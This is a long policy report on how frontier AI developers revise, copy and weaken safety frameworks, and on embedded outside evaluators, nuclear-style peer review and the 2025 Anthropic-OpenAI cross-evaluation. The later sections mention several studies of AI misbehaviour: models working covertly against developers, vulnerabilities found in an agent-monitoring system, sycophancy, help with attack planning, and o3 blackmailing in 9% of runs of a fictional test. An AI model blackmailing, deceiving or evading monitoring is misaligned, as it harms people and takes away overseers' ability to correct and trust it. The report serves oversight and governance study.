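| Meta stopped ruling out the release of a model that tests as "high" risk, and now allows it with sufficient safeguards | The changelog gives the old rule and the new one | Announced |
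| Microsoft will discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six | It was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access, and kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | Nothing, in a changelog of twelve items | Silent |

Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, S the number that are silent and P the number that the developer partially announced. The silent revision rate then has two forms:

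- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

A partial announcement counts as no announcement in the strict rate, because the reader still doesn't know what happened to the commitment. In the lenient rate, the developer gets credit for pointing to the right topic.

Developers published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. These eight contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which never published an account, so Zhu calculates no rate for it. Leaving xAI out makes the industry look somewhat better. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71%.

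A partial announcement can mislead more than silence. Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that accelerate AI research and gave doubling the historical pace as an example of what would cross it. In a later revision, it removed that figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A rival that read only the announcement would reasonably have assumed that the threshold had become more precise.

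#### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve pairs, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and in 75% of cases they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Under Zhu's rules, a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment counts as a weakening, but the share is still 70% without those mixed cases.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If those count as changes too, weakenings make up just under half of the total. The figure also gives every commitment the same weight, so it doesn't measure how much the frameworks weakened overall. In its 2026 revision, Meta loosened eleven commitments, tightened thirteen and added 57. These counts suggest a stronger framework, but one of the loosened commitments was the rule against releasing high-risk models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted Meta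 among the companies "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

Developers were also less open about changes that reflect badly on them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the general topic about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger.

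This finding is less certain than the overall rates because only 54 strengthenings had an account to compare, and some revisions had only two or four. The significance test also treats every change as independent. Zhu warns against relying on such a test to compare types of announcement, because changes within one revision tend to resemble each other, and the same objection applies here.

Zhu considers two explanations for these omissions. The first is that people who write a changelog may summarise a revision by theme and overlook individual commitments that changed under each theme. This would explain many omissions, but not why weakenings would be omitted more often than strengthenings. The second is decoupling, a gap between the structure an organisation displays and what it does, which would lead a company to advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu thinks decoupling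 fits the pattern better but draws no conclusion about intent. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is uncertain, so inattention could still account for most of the omissions.

#### What a better account looks like

Longer explanations don't seem to help much. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about the largest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 2.2 to 3.0. It explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made regardless of what others did. But by the strict measure, it did not address 58 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

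A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, works much better. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes them, and it has done so for five revisions, though not for that one. Zhu traced one of those revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying written summaries missed two on the strict measure. Readers still have to work out which edits matter, because a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted commitment.

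Keeping one's own copies is sensible, because on nine occasions a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but one changed which models Meta's framework covers. The framework originally applied to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or" and still called the document version 1.1, so two copies of version 1.1 can contain different rules.

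Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has the opposite problem, because outsiders can see a record of its changes but not the earlier texts. The framework is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and one section closely follows the wording of California's SB 53. The July 2026 version includes a changelog covering four versions since December 2025, but by the time Zhu collected them, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts the document. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in June "to better track the threat model of concern". Without the earlier text, a reader can't tell whether the threshold went up or down.

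#### How far to trust the figures

The study's main weakness is that Zhu, its sole author, was the only human to classify the changes. Zhu also wrote the classification rules, settled the disputed cases and held the hypothesis being tested. Claude models made the first pass through all 710 commitments and ran the reliability checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers studied.

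The checks show that the lenient rate depends more on judgement than the strict rate. After repeated model runs produced classifications that differed from the originals, Zhu re-examined 249 commitments. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, because many changes were reclassified from silent to partially announced. Two other Claude models then classified a sample of fifty. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a developer had announced a change was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

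The rate also depends on how finely a framework is divided. Counting whole sections instead of individual commitments gives a strict rate of 49%. Developers' own accounts therefore probably leave out or blur between half and two-thirds of the material changes, though the 30% figure warrants more caution. Nobody has measured this in other industries, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at reporting changes.

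### Failures that drop out of sight

A borrower also wants to know how a practice has turned out for the organisations that tried it. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) argues that vicarious learning, or learning from other organisations' experience, usually starts from a biased sample. The organisations available for study are those that survived, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of them. This bias exaggerates the success of risky practices most, because the firms they ruined are missing from the sample.

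Suppose, to take invented numbers, that half the firms using a risky practice fail with a result of −20 and vanish, while the survivors average +10. The true average is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5. Observers see only the survivors, so they prefer the practice to a safe one that yields +2, even though the safe one is better by seven points on average.

Observers can make this mistake even if they hear about some of the failures. If they see all of the survivors and a share s of the failures, the practice appears to yield (10 − 20s) / (1 + s). This stays above +2 until s passes 4/11, so an observer who saw a third of the failures would still choose the wrong practice.

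Safety failures rarely put leading AI developers out of business. More often, the record of the failure disappears. A developer might halve its testing period, release several models without trouble, and quietly fix one dangerous flaw discovered after release. Its competitors would see a company that moves faster with no apparent harm, while a developer that reported the same flaw would look less safe.

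Public records of accidents only partly correct for this. Help Net Security, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Most of these are failures that someone outside the company noticed. The count can also rise just because more people use AI, and it doesn't show the failure rate of any given safety practice.

Outsiders can't see the rarest failures because they haven't happened yet. If a practice carried a 1% chance of disaster a year and five companies followed it for five years, the chance that none of them had a disaster would be 78%. All five could have a clean record, and a sixth company could adopt the practice because of it.

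Hindsight distorts how people judge the failures that do become known. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell observes that people describe much the same decision as visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. He also concedes that knowing about the missing failures doesn't reveal what causes success, because there are too many variables and too much luck. His argument does give developers a reason to ask who else tried a practice, and what happened to them, before treating a rival's good results as evidence.

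### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some safety information private. Descriptions of safeguards can help attackers, and so can tests for dangerous knowledge. A full set of questions about making a biological weapon, with the correct answers, would teach the knowledge the test is supposed to detect. Companies also have trade secrets, and Wan and colleagues suggest that developers may treat their heavy investment in computing power as one.

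Fear of lawsuits is harder to defend as a reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks could expose a company to claims from customers, and that copyright cases discourage openness about training data. These motives are understandable, but the risks that might lead to claims are often the ones customers and other developers most need to know about.

Even good reasons for secrecy seldom justify withholding everything about a practice. Wan and colleagues argue that a company can disclose enough about its weight security to meet the Index's criterion with little or no loss of protection. Anthropic and Google both earned the point for this disclosure, though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information. A developer that tests for biological risks can keep its test questions private and still publish who ran the test, how many people took part, how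 hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and which result would have stopped the release. It can show the rest in confidence to an evaluator or a rival.

The trade secrets argument is harder to assess. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is largely a choice, because companies in the same market disclose such different amounts. IBM even published a $10 million cost estimate for one of its models. But the companies that disclose the most sell mainly to other businesses, and the developers thought to use the most computing power are the most secretive about it. A company at the frontier may well lose more than IBM would by describing how it trains a model. That is a reason to withhold training methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold the results of risk tests.

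A company that can't publish information can still say that the information exists. The Index often gives credit to a company that explains that a contract prevents disclosure or names the supplier that holds the figures. Similarly, a developer could state that it ran a safety test and is withholding the result for security reasons. Rivals would then know that the practice exists.

None of these reasons applies to changes in a public framework. Both versions are already published, so a list of the differences tells a thief, an attacker or a competitor nothing new. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, in a form that readers can check against the text.

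## What have AI developers taken from one another's safety policies?

The clearest thing AI developers have borrowed from one another is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 after developing it with METR. By the end of 2025, eleven more companies had their own frameworks. But borrowing has not always raised standards. Several companies have also adopted clauses that let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker, and in 2026 Anthropic made its promise to pause development depend on its rivals too.

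### How the framework spread

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Other leading companies then released their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, days before the AI Seoul Summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the next summit, in Paris, which the Seoul signatories had accepted as their deadline.

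The thresholds that the first three companies set for biological and chemical weapons show what they had in common by 2025 and where they differed:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| First threshold | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | The model gives such people meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
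| Next threshold | The model can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme | The model can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work itself with laboratory equipment | None |
| What follows | The company must have the safeguards it requires at that level | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at the next threshold, safeguards during development as well | The company applies a recommended level of security and other safeguards |

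All three developers use the same if-then rule. For their first threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI also describe almost the same person, someone with basic technical training but no expertise in weapons.

The companies chose different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline. If it used the tools available today, each new model from a rival would make OpenAI's own models look less dangerous.

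DeepMind's version is also looser about what happens when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI rules out releasing a model until its safeguards are good enough, while DeepMind calls its security levels recommendations and says they will be effective only if the whole field applies them.

Anthropic itself dropped one of its original promises. In 2023 the company committed to defining each safety level before it reached the one below. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company said its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, that policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had also promised. The EU's Code of Practice now has a requirement similar to the abandoned promise, under which signatories must define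 at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached.

Microsoft came closest to copying a rival's text, in this case OpenAI's. Microsoft rates dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI was already rating its models "medium" in 2024. Both companies reserve the critical rating for models that could help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". Magic and Meta also distinguish between helping unskilled people with known weapons and helping experts with new ones, so this distinction was common by 2025.

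### Why did so many companies adopt one?

OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had frameworks before Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, twenty months after publishing its policy. They therefore wrote their frameworks without knowing how well those safeguards worked. They may have learned from Anthropic how to organise a policy, but this is learning in a weaker sense than Rose's, because there were hardly any results to study.

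METR's connections probably explain much of the early spread. Its founder, Beth Barnes, was a researcher at OpenAI for three years, until 2022. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported in March 2024 that METR had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety testing and had partnered with the British government. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes its early work with these companies as informal pilots, for which they gave it some non-public access and free computing. This small organisation therefore had contacts at the first two companies to publish a framework and in the government that co-hosted the Seoul summit. The idea could plausibly have spread through these contacts, but they don't show who persuaded whom.

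Government pressure better explains the frameworks of early 2025. Three of the world's largest technology companies had a public deadline to meet, and they are unlikely to have reached the same conclusion in the same month by coincidence. The pressure was mild because the Seoul commitments were voluntary, but a signatory without a framework would have had to explain why in Paris.

Some of the frameworks may also be imitations. Cohere and NVIDIA pay more attention than most to risks in particular applications, such as discrimination. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contrasts this with frameworks that focus solely on catastrophic risk. A company that uses the same format to address different risks may mainly want to be seen to have a framework, or it may have reasonably decided that its own models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

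### Clauses that depend on a rival's safeguards

Developers have also adopted similar ways to relax their frameworks. A competitor-relative clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, mainly at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, found explicit or implicit versions of this clause in six companies' frameworks (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, October 2025).

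| Company | What the clause allowed in October 2025 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate it |
| OpenAI | Adjust safeguards if another developer releases a model of high or critical capability without comparable ones | Confirm the facts rigorously, add no meaningful risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share supporting information |
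| Google DeepMind | Adjust security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | None specific to rivals |
| Meta | Treat a model as critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model | None specific to rivals |
| Microsoft | Count only the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including models anyone can download | None specific to rivals |
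| Amazon | Count only the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools | None specific to rivals |

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a clause that allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing about an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. DeepMind added its own version in February 2025, and OpenAI did the same in April. The order suggests that DeepMind and OpenAI borrowed the idea, but the companies faced the same competition and could have had it separately.

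OpenAI's version is stricter than Anthropic's because it requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival it is responding to. In September 2025, DeepMind deleted a line saying that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it kept the provision on security. Anthropic and Meta have rewritten their frameworks since GovAI's analysis, so the table shows their older wording.

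The effects of the clauses at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could be harder to notice. If OpenAI uses its clause to lower safeguards for a model that has crossed the threshold, it must announce that it is doing so. Under Meta's clause, a rival's release could keep Meta's own model from ever counting as critical, so Meta would have nothing to announce. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

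The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if a dangerous model is already available elsewhere. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, a company loses money, time and customers by maintaining safeguards that don't stop the terrorist. Anthropic said that in such a case its own contribution to the risk would be "small". OpenAI said that a rival's conduct could limit how much its own safeguards achieved.

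### How matching a rival can raise the total risk

Whether that argument works depends on how easily attackers move between models. In an invented example, five companies have equally capable models, and attackers make 100 dangerous attempts a month on each one. Every company's safeguards stop 95% of attempts, so 25 a month succeed across the industry. Company A then weakens its safeguards until they stop only 80%, and the others match it one at a time.

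| Step | Successful attempts per month | Increase over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| All five companies stop 95% | 25 | |
| A drops to 80% | 40 | 60% |
| B matches A | 55 | 38% |
| C matches B | 70 | 27% |
| D matches C | 85 | 21% |
| E matches D | 100 | 18% |

Each company adds the same fifteen successful attempts, but each addition looks smaller than the last as a share of the growing total. E could truthfully say that it had added the smallest share, even though the industry has become four times as dangerous. Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic.

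The companies' argument is correct if every attacker hears about A's change and immediately moves to A's model. All 500 attempts then meet the weaker safeguards, and 100 succeed whatever B, C, D and E do.

Real attackers probably fall between these two cases. They may not know which model is riskiest, or may find a famous product easier to use than a more dangerous one they have to install themselves. They may also gain by combining two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions for the companies' argument and think the third, that combining models gives attackers no advantage, is unlikely to hold.

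The argument is weaker still for harms that don't involve an attacker. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second that does the same will harm its own users too. If each model independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2% with two models and nearly 5% with five.

A company also has to find out how strong its rival's safeguards are, and mistakes can push standards below those of the least careful company. Suppose A's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, but B can see only some of them and estimates 85%. B follows OpenAI's rule and stays a point above its estimate, at 86%. C underestimates B by the same five points and settles at 82%, and D does the same with C and settles at 78%. B, C and D each believe they are safer than the company they are responding to, but each one's safeguards are four points weaker.

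OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation should reduce such errors, but it is hard to meet. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that called for ASL-3 protections, and it would know much less about a rival's model. Two companies can also get equally good protection from quite different methods. And a company under commercial pressure has a motive to conclude that its competitor is careless.

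Williams and colleagues report no case of a company using one of these clauses, so the race to the bottom they describe is a prediction. They also suggest that companies have a reason to hesitate, because a developer that had recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then removed them to match a rival would find it hard to argue in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

### The EU's rule on reference models

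Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but they usually choose a safer baseline. One principle in European transport regulation is that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues point out that no regulator would let an aviation company lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

The EU's Code of Practice has a rule closer to the transport principle. It lets a signatory do less assessment work, such as skipping independent external evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have acceptable risks, so a reckless rival's model would not qualify. The new model must also score at most negligibly higher on relevant capability tests, and the signatory must have no reason to expect new kinds of serious harm from it.

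The signatory needs to know the reference model well, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that companies know their own models this well, but they seldom know a competitor's in such detail, so in practice most will have to use one of their own earlier models.

The Code's rule sets a much stricter test than a competitor-relative clause does, although the rule reduces the work of assessing a model, whereas the clause reduces the safeguards on it. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether EU law allows a company to judge safety risks relative to its competitors. For security, the Code does appear to allow comparison with models whose weights are already public. This is easier to justify, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one that anyone can download for free.

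### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic had promised in its earlier policies to pause development of any model it could not make adequately safe, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

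Anthropic argued that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe if others went ahead with weak safeguards, because the least careful companies would set the pace. It also argued that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Its new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

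This goes further than the previous version's clause about competitors, which applied only if the rival's safeguards were weaker. Under the new policy, a rival being close behind can be a reason not to stop, even if that rival is careful.

The *AI Safety Index* objected to promises to pause only with a clear lead. If several developers make this promise and none has a clear lead, none of them will pause. That could continue for years in a close race, which is probably when a pause would be most useful.

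The old promise also had a weakness, because a company that expected to fall behind by pausing would have been under great pressure to decide that its safeguards were adequate. With its new position, Anthropic may be describing more honestly what it would have done anyway. That would help rivals and regulators predict its behaviour, but it is no substitute for an agreement under which everyone stops.

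### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

A safety commitment that depends on rivals' actions is of little use unless someone can check those actions. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to do this in an essay that called for slower development of the most advanced models. Each developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the training of models and the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other developers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

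Later that month both companies signed a White House accord, along with Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This promise is much smaller because it doesn't specify how much the evaluator can see.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes the company's arrangement with METR. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture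 because evaluators may also work for other companies. For a similar reason, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. This is a considerable change. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. Shortly before the October announcement, both companies were still seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

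Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will be able to publish without approval but will receive less information than METR does.

Accenture is a more doubtful choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured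 Research*, although AI companies have given it free access to their models.

METR's first major findings showed both the value and the limits of inside access. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was technically accurate, but it would have given the wrong impression to an outsider who read only that version.

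METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers therefore have a better-informed conclusion than before, but must still take much of it on trust.

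### What OpenAI adopted

OpenAI announced its version on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate job:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
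- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that these assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. They come much closer to meeting the accord than to meeting Altman's promise:

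| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools on a par with the company's own risk teams | Models, data and records chosen for each project |
| Conversations with staff | Open, apart from three protected categories | For Apollo, people OpenAI has approved; assessors must tell OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | No company veto, only predefined removals | Apollo can publish but may have to remove confidential evidence; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
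| Checking whether the company keeps its commitments | METR can report on company practices | Not one of the four assignments |

The last difference is the most important, because checking commitments was the first job that Amodei gave the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks commitments. This looks like what Dolowitz and Marsh call incomplete transfer, since OpenAI took the idea of bringing evaluators inside but left out much of the access and one of the main purposes.

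Employees can tell an evaluator where to look. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that staff help outsiders find their blind spots and that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

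Staff may be cautious even with approved assessors. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. A limited project had also proved useful before the November announcement. One employee of METR and one of the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

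Some critics object to the arrangement at both companies. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company should not have the final say over what outsiders investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Gyges (2026) makes a similar case against Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close friends at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

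Anthropic later promised not to veto METR's findings, which addresses part of this criticism, but METR's access still depends on the company. Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot remove examiners because it dislikes their findings, and Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

OpenAI may still give the evaluators more access. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a broader study of its monitoring, but in November the two had not agreed what the study would cover.

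## How do rivals share what they do not publish?

METR now has people working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, where they see material that neither company shows the other. AI developers have tried learning from one another in confidence by testing each other's models and by exchanging warnings through a trade body. They could also inspect each other's sites, as American nuclear operators have done for more than forty years. The nuclear industry's system for confidential learning is more developed than any other industry's.

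### The nuclear industry's institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry oversees INPO but has given it "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on its 27 members.

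About every two years, INPO sends each plant a review team that includes experienced people from other companies' plants. The team watches operators at work, interviews staff, and compares what it finds with performance objectives the industry helped write. The members from other companies see how a rival's staff behave, which no document would show them, and they take what they learn back to their own plants.

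INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives hear at an annual meeting how their plants compare, so those whose plants do poorly are embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion they probably value most. A bad rating also costs money. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires the companies it covers to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

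The best-known case of this pressure is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO criticised the plant's management for years, with little result until the NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plan ignored failures at the top of the company. That criticism helped to remove the company's two most senior executives, who left in 1988.

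It is hard to measure how much safer INPO has made the industry. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators had gained experience. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC had noticed.

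Some evidence suggests that INPO's reviewers find things that the regulator's public assessments leave out. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations it had obtained with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues raised in all eight areas that INPO evaluated, according to *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Public Citizen considered it a scandal that the NRC was keeping the industry's candid view of itself from the public. A defender of INPO could reply that plant managers would have been less candid if they had expected the public to read the reports. Two members of Congress also requested the review that became GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

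INPO depended on conditions that AI developers only partly share. After Three Mile Island, another accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power in the United States. According to NRC documents, the industry recognized that every nuclear utility is "affected by the action of any one". The NRC could also close a plant whose owner ignored INPO. Most utilities at the time were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping one another.

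A disaster at one AI company could also bring restrictions on all of them. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and no American regulator has power over them comparable to the NRC's power to close a reactor. Their own channels for sharing information are much weaker than INPO:

| Channel | Who sees the private information | Who controls it | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO's plant reviews | The visiting team, INPO and the plant's managers | INPO, overseen by the operators | Very little |
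| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | Staff at both companies | The two companies | Two reports, with dangerous details removed |
| The Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Six member companies | The Forum and its members | General updates and some guidance |
| The Shared AI Findings Exchange (proposed) | Those who handle the confidential reports, and any organisation affected | A body that no single vendor controls | Tests, detection rules and advice |
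| METR's work inside Anthropic | METR's team | Anthropic grants access, and METR decides what to publish apart from agreed removals | METR's findings |

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, an exercise called a cross-evaluation. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison, and both published their reports on the same day in August. Both have since replaced all of these models, so the exercise is now mainly of interest for its method.

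Each company tested the other's models through the public API and relaxed some of its own filters that would have blocked the other's tests. Neither company tested the other's finished products, such as ChatGPT, which have additional safeguards. OpenAI could read the reasoning that the Claude models wrote out before answering, but Anthropic did not have the same access to OpenAI's models and had to leave out any test that required it. The companies exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

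In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 played a user in conversations of up to 80 turns with the model being tested, inventing situations from a list of 250 starting instructions. Another Claude model then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model was being tested. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to help with harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, and a direct request was often enough. o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best models. All the models showed some sycophancy, which included encouraging simulated users who seemed delusional, but Anthropic considered it less of a problem in o3 than in the others.

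OpenAI concentrated on whether models follow their instructions under pressure, resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), state facts accurately and avoid deception. The companies' figures need careful reading:

| Test | Result | Why the comparison is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional company (Anthropic) | o3 did it in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models |
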